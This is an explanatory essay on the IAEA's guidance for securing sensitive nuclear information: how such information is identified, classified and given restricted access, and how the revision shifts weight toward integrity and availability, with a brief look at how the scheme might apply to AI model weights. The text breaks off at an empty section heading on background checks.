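# IAEA guidance on protecting sensitive nuclear information, and how far it fits AI research and model weights

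## What the IAEA guidance is and the terms it uses

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and advises states on keeping nuclear material and facilities secure. Part of that advice covers which facts about a nuclear site could help someone attack it or steal from it, and how to protect those facts. The main guide on this is *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information*, which the agency issued in 2015 and is now revising.

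The guide illustrates the danger with a stolen security plan. An attacker who had a facility's physical protection plan would know what barriers to expect, how many guards there were and how they were armed, how large the response force was and roughly how long it would take to arrive. The plan would also show which targets inside were important, where they were and what protected them. This would remove most of the guesswork and make an attack more likely to succeed, although the attacker would still have to get past the defences. The IAEA also gives an example from transport, in which a would-be thief obtains a badly secured device that gives access to the details of a planned shipment and can then use them to plan the theft.

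### Where the guide sits

The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series has four tiers. The top tier is a single Fundamentals publication (No. 20), which sets out the objective and essential elements of a state's nuclear security regime. Below it, three sets of Recommendations list the measures states should take for nuclear material and facilities, for other radioactive material, and for material out of regulatory control. Implementing Guides explain how a state might carry out those measures, and Technical Guidance details particular techniques. The Korean blogger madso, working from the agency's February 2026 publication list, classes 23-G as an Implementing Guide, which matches its number, since G stands for guide and the technical texts carry a T. The IAEA's *NSS No. 42-G Computer Security for Nuclear Security* is on the same tier and leaves the general subject of information security to 23-G.

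The IAEA's guidance is advisory. Each state is entirely responsible for its own nuclear security, as the agency's Director General wrote in the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), and the agency helps when a state asks. The guidance does have some basis in treaty law. The IAEA's draft of the revised guide, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), traces the need to protect confidentiality to Fundamental Principle L in the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and to Article 7 of the international convention against nuclear terrorism. The draft cites both treaties only for confidentiality. The guidance also covers keeping information accurate and usable, and much of the revision is about giving those two aims more weight.

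### Information, objects and assets

Using one example throughout makes the terms easier to follow. Suppose someone in a canteen overhears two guards talking and learns that six people guard the site at night.

That count is already *information*, which the IAEA's 2015 guide defines as knowledge in any form, including thoughts and ideas, so it doesn't have to be written down. The IAEA's draft adds that information becomes meaningful and valuable only in context. The number six is useless to an adversary by itself but very useful once they know it refers to this site at night. They may not need to be told that, because people can often infer the context from enough fragments, perhaps just a uniform and a shift pattern.

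Now a shift supervisor types the count into the night roster and puts a label on it. The roster is an *information object*. Under the 2015 definition, that is roughly any grouping of information that has value to an organisation and shares a use, a purpose, a risk or a form of storage. The draft definition is narrower and lists three characteristics: the contents have something in common, the object carries enough context for someone to assess it, and someone can label it. The label matters in practice because rules such as "lock this away" or "show this only to the night shift" have to be attached to something. Nobody can attach a rule to a remark over lunch, so the draft relies on "untargeted measures" for remarks, such as training staff in information security.

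The supervisor then saves the roster on a server. The server is an *information asset*, meaning equipment that stores, processes, controls or transmits information. Assets need not be digital, so a safe with a mechanical lock is also one. People do many of the same things as assets, since they remember, pass on and act on what they know, but the draft treats individuals as a separate category alongside assets.

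By this stage the same count exists in the eavesdropper's memory, in the roster and on the server, so wiping the server does not remove it from the eavesdropper's memory. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a 2026 conference paper by StJohn-Green and a co-author written in support of the revision, emphasizes this difference between information and physical material. A thief can copy information and leave the original in place, so an intact safe is little evidence that nothing was stolen.

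### What makes information sensitive

*Sensitive information* is information in any form, including software, that could compromise nuclear security if someone without authority disclosed, altered or destroyed it, or stopped others from using it. Whether information qualifies depends on those consequences, not on whether its subject sounds nuclear or it already carries a marking. A site's canteen menu is presumably not sensitive, but the guard count is, because it helps an attacker decide how many people to bring.

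The definition has several verbs in it because information can go wrong in more than one way, and the IAEA sorts these under three properties that are standard in information security:

- *Confidentiality* means that unauthorised people, organisations and processes do not get the information. The eavesdropper has broken it.
- *Integrity* means that the information is accurate and complete. If an insider edits the roster from six to three, the supervisor sends three guards out and believes the site has full cover.
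- *Availability* means that authorised users can get at the information when they need it. If the server fails at the change of shift, nobody can check who should be at which post.

In the second and third cases, the site becomes less secure even if the roster stays secret and the attacker learns nothing. Measures that protect one of the three properties can also weaken another, as the IAEA acknowledges. For example, encrypting the roster and giving the key to only one person protects confidentiality, but nobody can read the roster on a night when that person is ill.

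How much protection the roster then gets depends on the *graded approach*, under which measures become stricter as the consequences of compromise become worse. An operator may see the configuration of a safety control system as routine paperwork, while an attacker may see a weakness to exploit. The guidance therefore bases protection on the highest impact anyone could achieve with the information, and calls for a review of the measures if a previously unknown consequence comes to light.

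The last two basic terms are rules about access. *Need to know* limits people, processes and systems to what their authorised work requires, so the night supervisor can see tonight's roster but not the alarm codes. *Least privilege* limits what a person or machine can do. For example, a backup program on the server needs permission to copy the roster but not to edit it. The 2015 guide pairs need to know with "need to hold", while the draft pairs it with least privilege.

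These working definitions do not all have the same standing. A reviewer objected that the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, the body of state representatives that reviews these texts, had never approved the joint safety and security glossary. In response, the IAEA (2025) moved its explanations of the three properties, need to know and least privilege into footnotes of the draft. The draft quotes its definition of sensitive information from the Fundamentals, two tiers above the Implementing Guides. A revised Implementing Guide can therefore explain the term at greater length but should not change its definition.

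### What falls within the scope

The 2015 guide covers civil uses of nuclear and other radioactive material, and the associated facilities and activities, but not military programmes. It focuses on material and facilities under regulatory control, though the IAEA asks states to apply the general advice to lost or stolen material as far as it fits. The guide is meant for governments, facility managers, security staff, contractors, and anyone else with legitimate access to sensitive information.

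The IAEA's draft keeps that scope but defines one of its limits more precisely. It excludes information that matters to an organisation's operations or finances but whose compromise would not affect nuclear security or its overlap with nuclear safety. A reactor vendor's pricing is therefore out of scope. The roster is still in scope, even though it has no market value. The draft also excludes information that a state classifies for reasons unconnected with nuclear security.

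### What the revision changes

The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022), the planning paper for the new text, gives the agency's reasons for revising 23-G. IAEA staff had reviewed 23-G in 2021, the year the computer security guide came out, and found that 23-G needed updating. The planning paper lists three changes brought about by computers. Computers gather and move large quantities of information, which makes any single compromise worse. They take physical actions automatically based on data. Anyone who can falsify that data can cause a machine or a human operator to do the wrong thing.

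The last two are about integrity and availability, and the draft gives both more space. It advises putting them ahead of confidentiality wherever their loss would do more damage to security or safety. Its example is a calibration table, which a plant uses to convert raw sensor values into readings. The table would probably be worth little to a spy, but someone who alters it may upset several functions at once. If the consequences are high, the table, the sensor values, the algorithm and the associated set points therefore all count as sensitive. StJohn-Green describes an attacker who feeds a constant "low" reading to the pump controller of a spent fuel pool while operators are topping it up, so the pump keeps running until the pool floods the hall.

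The guidance uses a model that links information to functions, where a function is a set of activities designed to achieve a specific objective. Information objects represent abstract information, individuals and information assets use those objects, and what they do affects a function. In the guard count example, the number is the abstract information, the roster is the object, the supervisor is the individual, the server is the asset, and guarding the gate is the function. An attacker usually wants to affect the function. To leave the gate short of guards, an attacker could bribe the supervisor, edit the roster, disable the server, or plant a false number before anyone writes it down. According to the guidance, a defender has fewer places to intervene, because conventional measures apply mostly to objects, assets and people.

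The draft also organizes protection around a four-stage life cycle: creating, processing, using and disposing. The supervisor creates the roster when she writes down the count and judges how sensitive it is. Copying it to the server is processing, posting guards according to it is using, and destroying or archiving it at the end is disposing. Processing and using are easy to confuse, but in StJohn-Green's description, processing can affect the three properties, while using relies on them already being sound.

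The IAEA's 2015 guide already told organisations to address all three properties, listed intangible knowledge among the things to secure, and asked for specific attention to accumulations of information. StJohn-Green, who thinks the change since then is very big, goes too far in describing the guide as concerned almost exclusively with the physical containment of tangible objects. The criticism is much stronger on classification, the sorting of information into levels that set how strictly people must handle it. The 2015 guide groups information by what would follow from unauthorised *disclosure*, so it has no obvious place for a document like the calibration table, which would be harmless to publish but disastrous to alter.

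### Whether the revision is in force

The draft states at the start that it supersedes 23-G, but this will take effect only when the IAEA publishes it. According to WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025), a summary from a nuclear transport industry body, the guidance committee proposed a revised title and scope in 2025 and sent the text for silent approval, meaning that it passes unless a member objects. The draft of 10 October 2025 is at "Step 12", when a Deputy Director General decides whether the text needs more consultation and the agency's editors review it. For a guide of this tier, the only remaining step is publication, which the 2022 plan targeted for 2026.

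The German reactor safety organisation GRS tracks the text under its working number, and GRS's *NST070* page still listed it at Step 12 in early 2026. StJohn-Green's paper, from the same year, describes it as a draft throughout. Neither source is later than the first half of 2026, so the IAEA may have issued the final version since. On the available evidence, the 2015 guide is the current edition, and the draft wording could still change. The IAEA is also revising the tiers above this guidance, the Fundamentals and all three sets of Recommendations, so the definition of sensitive information could change too.

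### The AI information in question

Companies that develop advanced AI also hold information that others want to steal or tamper with. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model. A *training recipe* is the data choices, algorithms, settings and procedures that a developer used to produce the model. *Unpublished AI research* is the findings and methods that a developer has not released, including failed attempts.

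Unless a model does a job that matters to nuclear security, all three are outside the IAEA's scope. The question is how far the IAEA's steps (identify the sensitive information, classify it, control access, handle it properly, secure the computers) would fit them anyway. The first step is awkward to apply because a business reason alone doesn't make information sensitive under the IAEA's test, and a developer has business reasons to guard nearly everything on that list. Anyone borrowing the method would first have to define the harm that replaces "could compromise nuclear security".

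## Identifying which nuclear information is sensitive

Much of the information about a nuclear plant would not help an attacker. The IAEA's *NST070, Information Security for Nuclear Security* (2025) is a table of states' comments on the revised guide, with the agency's replies. In one comment, Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, asked to keep the old title, "Security of Nuclear Information". The agency refused, partly because a lot of nuclear information is not sensitive and so falls outside the guide. Someone therefore has to identify the sensitive information before anyone can classify or protect it.

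### Five questions

The IAEA's October 2025 draft leaves the exact method to each state's *competent authority*, the government body that sets and enforces the rules, often the nuclear regulator. The draft does supply criteria, though they are scattered over two chapters and an annex. In working order, they come to five questions about any piece of information:

1. Which function does it support? Examples are detecting intruders, keeping the chain reaction under control, and keeping track of nuclear material. Information about a weakness in one of these functions counts too.
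2. What happens to that function if the information leaks, if someone alters it, or if it is missing when staff need it?
3. What could an adversary do with it?
4. Is it already public, or has it leaked before?
5. What does it reveal in combination with other information?

The second question also covers indirect harm. A burglar can use a stolen alarm code directly, while a falsified stock record does harm by misleading an inspector into concluding that nothing is missing. Rosatom asked for the criteria to include indirect harm, according to the IAEA's *Information Security for Nuclear Security (NST070)*, a table of comments on an earlier draft. The current draft lists it as a separate criterion.

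### Where the line falls

Annex II of the IAEA's draft is a long table of examples, each with a rating and a reason. The ratings are illustrative, and each state makes its own decisions. Neighbouring rows often get opposite ratings, and comparing them is the quickest way to see how the questions work.

The existence of a guard force and a general description of what it can do are not sensitive. Governments and operators often publicise both to reassure people and perhaps to deter attackers. But the number of guards on each shift at a particular site is sensitive, because it is information about one place that a reader could act on.

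A general map showing a facility's location and boundary is also not sensitive. The draft leaves it unprotected because anyone can find one online, so protecting it would achieve nothing, though the map is presumably of some use to an attacker. Construction details of the plant's *vital areas*, the parts where sabotage could lead to a serious release of radiation, are sensitive because they could help an attacker choose a target and get past the defences.

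Nuclear accounting gives the most instructive set of rows. Plants that process nuclear material regularly compare the amount in their records with the amount they measure. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*. Measurements are never perfect, so it is rarely zero, and a shortfall is not proof of theft. The draft rates four pieces of information about it in four different ways:

| Information | Rating in the draft | Reason |
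|---|---|---|
| A site's annual figure, without showing which part of the site it comes from | Not sensitive | Many states publish such figures |
| The figure for one accounting area or measurement point | Availability | Accurate accounting is harder without it |
| The margin of error on the figures | Integrity | Changing it could hide a real discrepancy |
| The investigation of a particular loss | Confidentiality | The culprits could learn of it and change their methods |

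The annual figure adds up a year of small errors across a whole site, so a thief learns very little from it. The investigation covers one loss in one place, where a suspect may still work, and stays confidential unless someone formally approves its release.

Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, objected to the column of ratings in the annex. It argued that every piece of sensitive information has to be available to somebody and most information has to be accurate, so a properly checked column might list confidentiality, integrity and availability on every row and be uninformative. The IAEA acknowledged the point but kept the column because people had said during consultations that they valued the annex. It also added a warning that the entries are only examples.

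The margin of error in the table above, for example, is rated for integrity only, but elsewhere in the annex the alarm limits for missing material at a particular plant are rated for confidentiality. A thief who knew either could try to keep each theft too small to notice, so a security officer would be wrong to treat the integrity rating as permission to publish the margin of error.

### Information that is dangerous to alter

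If a site asked only about leaks, it would miss the sensor calibration table, which is of little use to a spy but dangerous if someone alters it. Every instrument that relies on the altered table could show the wrong value even though the sensors work perfectly. The plant's copy would need protection against tampering even if the manufacturer had published the same table on its website. The answer to the fourth question can therefore determine only whether to keep information secret.

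ENISS, which represents European nuclear operators, wanted this kind of information left out of the guide. It argued that the state should regulate information only where its spread could do harm, and that sensor values are technical data for which the operator, who is already responsible for safety, should set the rules. The IAEA rejected this, saying that a deliberate act against information in a safety system could lead to a nuclear event. ENISS may well be right that operators know their instruments best, but the readings are equally useful to a saboteur whoever writes the rules.

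France made a narrower objection, which the IAEA accepted. The French ministry pointed out that if separate, dedicated sensors still keep the reactor safe, losing the ordinary controls mostly means that the reactor cannot run. That is a problem for the operator but perhaps not for the state. The IAEA reworded its example to refer to sensors that ensure a safety function. Information about one sensor could therefore be sensitive while information about another of the same make on the same reactor is not, depending on what each sensor is for.

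### Information that is already public

The IAEA notes that when information is already public or has leaked before, it may be impractical to give it a classification level (Secret, Confidential or Restricted in the agency's example) and keep managing it at that level. Such information may still be harmful.

The law sometimes requires disclosure of information that a state might otherwise treat as sensitive. The draft lists the quantity and form of radioactive material in transport as potentially sensitive, but safety regulations may require the sender to display both on the package. According to the IAEA's comment table, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority asked for a footnote about this because emergency crews at an accident need to judge how dangerous the contents are. Anyone beside the lorry can read the label, but it doesn't show future routes, so it still makes sense to protect those.

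The IAEA treats old information as sensitive if it is still relevant, so age is a poor guide to whether information is safe to release. If a wall is still there, a thirty-year-old drawing of it is as useful as a new one.

### Harmless documents that become sensitive together

The fifth question is the hardest to answer, because the danger comes from several documents read together. In an invented example, a plant is about to send spent fuel away by road. The local council posts a notice closing the lane past the north gate from 1 to 5 a.m. on 14 March, so that residents can plan around it. In its newsletter, the haulage company congratulates two drivers on qualifying for the trailer that carries spent fuel, and mentions that their first trip is in the middle of the month. The plant emails its neighbours to apologise in advance for the noise of a police escort that week.

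Each of these notices is ordinary courtesy or publicity, but someone who reads all three knows the cargo, the gate and a four-hour window for its departure. Annex II rates transport security plans, which can include routes and times, as confidential. Together, the notices disclose a good part of such a plan, even though the plan itself is presumably stored securely. The plant does not have to suppress all three. If the newsletter leaves out the trip and the apology goes out after the shipment, readers will know beforehand only that a road is closed, which could be for almost any reason.

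The IAEA advises that an organisation may manage such items as sensitive when the relationship between them gives an adversary extra context. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission pressed for the main text to cover this, and it now does. A large collection of sensitive documents may also need stricter protection than any one of them would need alone. For example, the theft of security plans from a server that holds them for every plant in the country would expose all the plants rather than just one.

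Nobody can compare every document with every other, so the draft focuses on "points of aggregation", the physical or logical places where information collects, such as a records room or a shared drive. This is sensible, but it would have missed the three notices, which came from three organisations and might never have been in the same place until an attacker put them together.

### How identification fails

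The person who holds a piece of information often can't see how an attacker could use it. One of the IAEA's examples of sensitive information is a weakness in a minor system that suggests the same weakness in a more important one. For example, a technician might report that the electronic lock on the bicycle store opens whenever the power fails, and file it as a routine repair. If the alarm station has the same lock, an attacker who reads the repair log could learn to get in by cutting the power. The IAEA also asks assessors to consider how a leak would affect other organisations, which in this case may use the same lock.

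People also value the same item differently, and according to the draft, it can be difficult to determine who should decide. Australia proposed that everyone measure information by the harm it could do relative to the *design basis threat*, the official description of the attackers that a site must be able to withstand. The IAEA accepted the idea. However, the design basis threat is itself sensitive, so someone assessing a document may not be allowed to read the threat description and will need guidance from people who have read it. The IAEA's 2015 guide, *Security of Nuclear Information*, already asked competent authorities to write such guidance in line with the national threat assessment and with help from the people who use nuclear material.

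People discuss and forward information before anyone has labelled it, and a later label does not protect copies already sent. The 2015 guide notes that protection can usually be relaxed later, but tightening it may be impossible or pointless once the information has spread. A correct judgment about sensitivity can also become outdated. Cuba's comments on the earlier draft raised the case of information that nobody had thought sensitive until, for example, an armed conflict reached the area.

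Under the IAEA's draft, staff should handle information conservatively if they have identified it as sensitive but have not yet classified it, so that they don't share it inappropriately while they wait for a decision. For example, an engineer who finds a flaw in the alarm system might show the report only to the people who have to fix it until someone has set its classification level.

Sweden's radiation safety authority had proposed a broader version of this rule, covering all information that had not yet been classified, to prevent the disclosure of anything "later proven to be sensitive". The draft's version applies only after someone has recognised the information as sensitive, so it would not cover the bicycle lock case, where the technician never suspected that his report was sensitive. The Swedish rule would have covered his report, but also every other repair report on the site,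 so an agency that wants a workable scheme might prefer the narrower version. That version helps when classification is delayed, but not when staff fail to notice that information is sensitive, which seems the more serious problem. For that, the draft has to rely on training and on guidance that staff can easily understand.

### Where the guide stops: technological know-how

The list of sensitive subjects in the IAEA's 2015 guide includes "details of sensitive technology", which the corresponding list in the October 2025 draft omits. The draft also makes two smaller deletions of a similar kind. The 2015 guide mentions "design information useful in developing a device" among the things that could help someone make a nuclear explosive or a radiological weapon, and it tells trainers to warn staff about hostile intelligence services seeking "technology transfer". The draft drops both phrases,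 though it still mentions espionage and the illegal production of an improvised nuclear device.

The draft still covers some technology. Annex II has a section called "Nuclear technology" with four entries: live operating data and control settings for processing nuclear material, designs of new technologies submitted for licensing, instructions for taking devices apart to reach the radioactive source, and studies of weaknesses in designs. The draft treats a new reactor design as sensitive because it could help an adversary find ways to compromise the plant's systems, and does not mention that someone might copy the design.

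The five questions could give a low rating to stolen drawings of the rotor, the spinning part of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, or miss them altogether. The questions are mostly about someone who wants to break into a plant or sabotage it. The drawings would be much less valuable to that person than to a government that wanted to enrich uranium for a weapon.

National secrecy laws and export controls cover most of this information instead. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has a separate category, Restricted Data, for information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of material such as enriched uranium. The category is defined by subject, so information can qualify without anyone showing that it would help an attacker at a particular site. For transfers abroad, the governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group follow common export guidelines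 that apply to enrichment technology as well as equipment, with exceptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain. The details vary by country and are outside the scope of the IAEA's draft.

Both systems apply in an enrichment plant. The IAEA's guide covers the guard roster, while the rotor drawings fall mainly under secrecy and export law. The centrifuges' control settings can fall under both, because a saboteur could alter them and a foreign government could learn from them.

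## Assigning a classification level

The IAEA's 2015 guide describes a class as a group of information whose disclosure would have similar consequences, so everything in it gets similar protection. Someone judges how much harm a document could do and labels it accordingly. The label determines where the document is locked up, how it is sent and who may read it, so a cleaner who finds a stray document marked "Confidential" can know what to do with it without understanding its contents.

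The IAEA's Annex I defines three example levels by the harm a breach would cause, but each state and organisation writes its own handling rules. The 2015 guide asks organisations to set minimum standards for each level in their security plans, such as the encryption method for sending a document electronically. Background checks also become more thorough as the level rises, and an organisation may do none for the lowest levels.

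### What each level means

The IAEA's October 2025 draft starts from a continuous scale of impact. The competent authority can cut the scale into levels or adopt the levels that the state already uses. The agency's example has three: Secret, Confidential and Restricted. These are the main criteria in the 2015 guide:

| Type of harm | Secret | Confidential | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a facility or shipment | Grave damage | Serious damage | Significant damage |
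| Diplomatic | International tension, or serious damage to relations between governments | Damage to relations | Adverse effect on relations |
| Personal | Direct threat to life, or serious harm to someone's security or liberty | Harm to someone's security or liberty | Substantial distress |
| Economic | Substantial material damage to national finances or economic interests | Severe harm to the finances of a major organisation | Financial loss to a person or company |

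Only the top row is specifically nuclear. The others would suit a foreign ministry or a police force just as well, and most of the wording closely follows a marking scheme that the British government once used in every department. A document that would help an attacker only a little can therefore still get a high level. For example, leaking a threat assessment that accuses a neighbouring country of sheltering militants could seriously damage relations. But a reactor vendor's pricing remains out of scope despite the economic criteria, even though its loss might meet the test for Restricted.

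The annex does not define "grave", "serious" or "significant". The criterion for Secret is also too broad if read literally, because it covers anything useful to someone planning an act that could cause grave damage. At a large reactor, the worst possible act is the same whichever document the attacker has read, and almost any fact about the site is somewhat useful. To avoid labelling everything Secret, whoever classifies a document must also judge how much it would improve the attacker's chances, and the annex gives no measure for this.

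The draft makes the personal criteria less clear. In the 2015 guide, harm to someone's security or liberty counts as Secret only if it is serious. The draft drops the word "seriously", so a threat to one person's security meets the tests for both Secret and Confidential. This looks like an editing mistake that the agency could still correct before publication.

Many states have a higher level, Top Secret. The IAEA leaves it out of the example because civil nuclear organisations almost never use it. The agency doesn't explain why they rarely use it, but states generally reserve Top Secret for information that could do exceptional harm to the whole country if disclosed, such as the identity of an intelligence source, while most plant documents concern the defences of one site. The draft's one exception fits this explanation, since it allows that Top Secret might be justified for highly sensitive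 intelligence about a specific and imminent threat to a facility or its material.

### Five documents from an invented plant

Annex II does not assign levels to its examples. ("Confidentiality" beside an item in the draft's table refers to the property that needs protection, not the level called Confidential.) The levels below are therefore only one reasonable reading of the criteria, for an imaginary nuclear power station.

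**The site security plan is classified Secret** because it reveals both the targets and the defences. Few documents would do more to raise an attacker's chances of causing a release of radiation.

Next week's night roster for the guards is classified as Confidential. Attackers could learn from it how many guards they would face, but not how the alarms work or which rooms to head for. It is also out of date after a week.

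The home addresses of staff who hold keys to the fuel store are Confidential. They meet the personal criterion because a criminal could use them to threaten a keyholder or the keyholder's family, even though they reveal nothing about the building.

Instructions for delivery drivers belong at the Restricted level. They explain which gate to use, what identification to bring and how guards search a lorry. This would be of some use to someone trying to hide in a lorry, but drivers see most of it on every visit. The plant also has to send the instructions to dozens of haulage firms, which would be difficult at a higher classification level.

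Two classifiers disagree about whether a camera repair request should be Confidential or Secret. The camera watches part of the north fence and goes blank for ten minutes at sunrise. According to the request, no other camera covers the gap, and the repair is three weeks away. One classifier chooses Confidential because the fence also has vibration sensors, so an intruder would probably still set off an alarm. The other chooses Secret because an attack that began at the gap could cause grave damage, and the IAEA bases protection on the highest impact anyone could achieve.

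Both classifiers have applied the criteria competently. They disagree about how far to rely on the plant's other defences, and a clearer definition of "grave" would not settle that. If the repair contractor's technicians are cleared only to Confidential, labelling the request Secret might delay the work and leave the gap open longer. The plant could avoid this by keeping the full report at Secret and giving the technicians a work order that describes the fault but does not mention the missing coverage.

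### Choosing the number of levels

The IAEA advises against very complicated schemes, which are cumbersome, and against very simple ones, which are imprecise. If the invented plant had only one level, it would have to protect the security plan and the drivers' instructions in the same way, so either the plan would be too easy to obtain or every lorry driver would need a thorough background check. With ten levels, the plant could in theory match protection to harm more closely, but its classifiers already disagree about the camera when they have only three levels to choose from.

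*Overclassification* means requiring stricter protection than the information needs. It costs money and can conflict with a state's policies on transparency. The 2015 guide adds that it can make the labels less meaningful to the people who use them. The draft omits this point, although it may be the most important one for security. If staff keep finding "Secret" on trivial documents, they may well become careless with sensitive ones such as the security plan.

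*Underclassification* exposes information to an unacceptable risk of compromise. A classifier who sets a level too low may be blamed for a leak, but few people will complain about unnecessary protection. Classifiers therefore have a reason to err upwards even when this is bad for the organisation. The draft asks the authority to provide guidance that staff can easily understand, which might help by giving classifiers something to cite when they choose a lower level.

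### Restricting distribution with caveats

A level indicates how much harm a document could do, but two documents at the same level may have to be limited to different readers. *Caveats* are extra markings that limit distribution further. The draft's examples include "No further distribution", "Distribution controlled by the originator" and "Not releasable to foreign nationals", the last of which is new since 2015.

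Caveats can make a lower-level document harder to obtain than a higher-level one. Suppose a foreign engineer at the plant has clearance for Secret. She may read a Secret report on the reactor's control system if she needs it for her work, but not a Restricted note marked "Not releasable to foreign nationals". Without the caveat, the plant might have raised the note's level just to keep it from her, even though disclosing it would do no more harm.

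### Who sets the level and who may change it

Under the IAEA's 2015 guide, the person who creates a document chooses its classification level. They use the competent authority's classification guide, which groups information by topic and indicates how sensitive each topic is. People who receive the document may not change the level without the originator's permission, but they may challenge it, and sometimes should. For example, if a regulator finds that an operator's label conflicts with the law, it should tell the operator to change it.

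The originator's control prevents copies of the same document from having different labels. If the originator no longer exists, the successor organisation takes over so that the document doesn't get stuck at the wrong level. If nobody can trace a successor, whoever holds the document may change the level after consulting the authorities. Everyone the change might affect, including people who previously held a copy, should be told as far as possible.

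In its comments on an earlier draft of the IAEA's revised *Information Security for Nuclear Security*, the operators' group ENISS complained that the draft did not specify who was responsible for classifying information. It also suggested limiting state rules to very sensitive information and letting operators add classifications of their own. The IAEA accepted the complaint, and in the October 2025 draft it tells the competent authority to name those responsible. It replied to the suggestion that the exact classification "remains a sovereign decision", so each state can decide how much freedom to give its operators.

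### Why secrecy labels don't suit integrity and availability

Marking a document "Secret" instructs staff to restrict who can see it. This is wrong for an emergency contact list, which does the most harm if nobody can find it during an accident. It is not much better for the sensor calibration table from the earlier examples. Locking the table away might stop an outsider from altering it, but it would also stop engineers from comparing it with their own copies and noticing a wrong number.

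A label also doesn't show that the contents are genuine. A saboteur can change one value in the table and leave "Secret" printed at the top. StJohn-Green objects more generally that organisations mark documents and apply standard controls without analysing how people use and trust the information. The objection is particularly strong for sensor readings, which often go straight from an instrument to a controller without anyone reading a label. In such cases the equipment has to enforce the restrictions, and the draft asks authorities to consider whether that is practical.

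The IAEA's draft applies the Annex I definitions to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the annex still fits disclosure best. An altered calibration table is hardly "of use to an adversary planning" an attack, because altering it may itself be the attack. The draft has added attacks on integrity and availability to the annex's list of possible adversary actions, but the sentence introducing the list still refers only to unauthorised disclosure.

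The draft offers three remedies, which a state may combine:

- **Stretch the existing labels.** "Secret" would mean that any compromise, including alteration or loss, could do grave damage. Staff would have no new words to learn, but the label would not tell them which measures to take. Someone who saw "Secret" on the calibration table would probably hide it, when the important thing is to control who can edit it.
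- **Grade each property separately.** The draft's example labels are "Secret-C, Confidential-I, Restricted-A", where the letters stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The calibration table might have no grade for confidentiality, Secret for integrity and Confidential for availability. This is precise, but the IAEA warns that it could be too complicated for users. If each property can have any of the three levels or none, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations.
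- **Let software manage the grades.** An information management system would store and enforce the separate grades while showing users something simpler. An engineer who opened the table might see only "Anyone on site may read this. Two people must approve any change."

Software seems the best of these for a large plant that already keeps its documents on a central system. Staff would get instructions they can follow without interpreting a label, and, as the draft points out, protection would depend less on the understanding of the person classifying the document. But the software cannot enforce its rules on printed copies, and anyone who tampers with those rules could weaken the protection of thousands of documents at once. A small firm with a few radioactive sources might do better with the old labels and a written instruction on each document whose accuracy or availability matters.

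### Lowering a level is easier than raising it

Suppose the plant labels a drawing of its cable routes Restricted and sends it to twelve contractors. A year later, an engineer notices that two cables supply both alarm stations. The plant can change the label to Secret and ask for the copies back, but it can't know who has photographed or remembers the drawing. Moving one of the cables might be the only reliable remedy.

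This is a reason to start high when the harm is uncertain. The IAEA does not go that far, and asks the original classifier to balance caution against availability and transparency. A high starting level does little harm only if someone later lowers it, so both versions of the guide call for a default period after which someone reviews the classification. The draft adds that organisations should document and justify each change. Reasons for a change can include new threats, new technology or a change in the plant's operating status. For instance, if the plant had shut down for good and removed all its fuel, the cable drawing might no longer need to be Secret.

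Raising a level late is much less of a problem for integrity. If the plant gives its calibration table too low a level for a year, it can check the table against a trusted copy, correct any changes and restrict editing from then on. It doesn't matter how many people have read the table in the meantime. However, the plant cannot undo any damage that a false value has already caused.

### How Britain and the United States depart from the example

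Britain's old classification scheme has much the same wording as the IAEA's example in Annex I, but its current scheme does not resemble that example. In April 2014, the year before the IAEA published its guide, the British government abolished Restricted and Confidential and moved to three levels: Official, Secret and Top Secret. Most government information is Official. Within that level, staff mark information that needs extra care "Official-Sensitive".

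The civil nuclear industry uses the same levels. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes a classification policy that lists nuclear topics and the level for each. It also uses the marking "SNI", for *sensitive nuclear information*, so that a reader can tell a plant's sensitive documents from, say, a sensitive personnel file. In British law, this category includes information about enriching uranium, which the IAEA's draft mostly leaves to other rules.

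The United States protects much of the security information about its nuclear power stations without classifying it. It uses a legal category called *Safeguards Information*, which falls under section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act and is separate from Restricted Data and other classified information. The category covers subjects such as alarm layouts and the size and weapons of the response force. Readers need a background check and a reason to know the information, but not the security clearance that Secret documents require. A variant called "Modified Handling" applies lighter rules to information about certain less dangerous materials and facilities.

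The law also tries to limit overprotection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may restrict information only if disclosing it is reasonably likely to significantly harm the public or national security by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely. It must then apply the minimum restrictions needed to prevent that harm.

An American plant would not have to decide whether the faulty camera could lead to "serious" or "grave" damage, because it would use a single main category. The Commission's rules cover reports that reveal uncorrected weaknesses in a security system, so the repair request would probably qualify as Safeguards Information until the camera was fixed. The plant would then have to assess whether the request could still help an attacker, for example by showing that the same type of camera tends to fail.

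## Deciding who may see sensitive information

A document's classification level affects how thoroughly a plant has to check the people who read it, but doesn't determine who may read it. At the invented power station, most people cleared for Secret have no reason to read most of the Secret documents, and the plant should refuse them if they ask.

### Three conditions for access

In its 2015 guide, the IAEA advises organisations to limit sensitive information to people who have passed a trustworthiness check suited to its classification level, have the necessary authority, and need the information for their duties. A security clearance covers only the first of these conditions, though people often treat it as covering all three.

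Suppose three employees ask for the drawings of the alarm system, which are classified Secret. A chemist has Secret clearance and is curious about how the alarms work, but the plant refuses because she doesn't need the drawings for her job, which is testing the cooling water. A newly hired alarm technician does need them, but he must wait until his background check is finished. An experienced technician on loan from another site has clearance and needs the drawings to repair a fault, but he must also wait until someone responsible for them approves his access, even though approval is almost certain.

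The plant has already decided that the chemist is trustworthy, but background checks miss things, and honest people lose laptops and fall for tricks. The IAEA's draft adds that the risk is greater when people share information without understanding its potential value. A chemist is less likely than an alarm technician to know which details of an alarm drawing she shouldn't mention to a friend.

Requiring approval, even for someone who has the clearance and the need to know, makes a particular person answerable for the decision and gives the plant a specific permission it can cancel later.

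### What a background check covers

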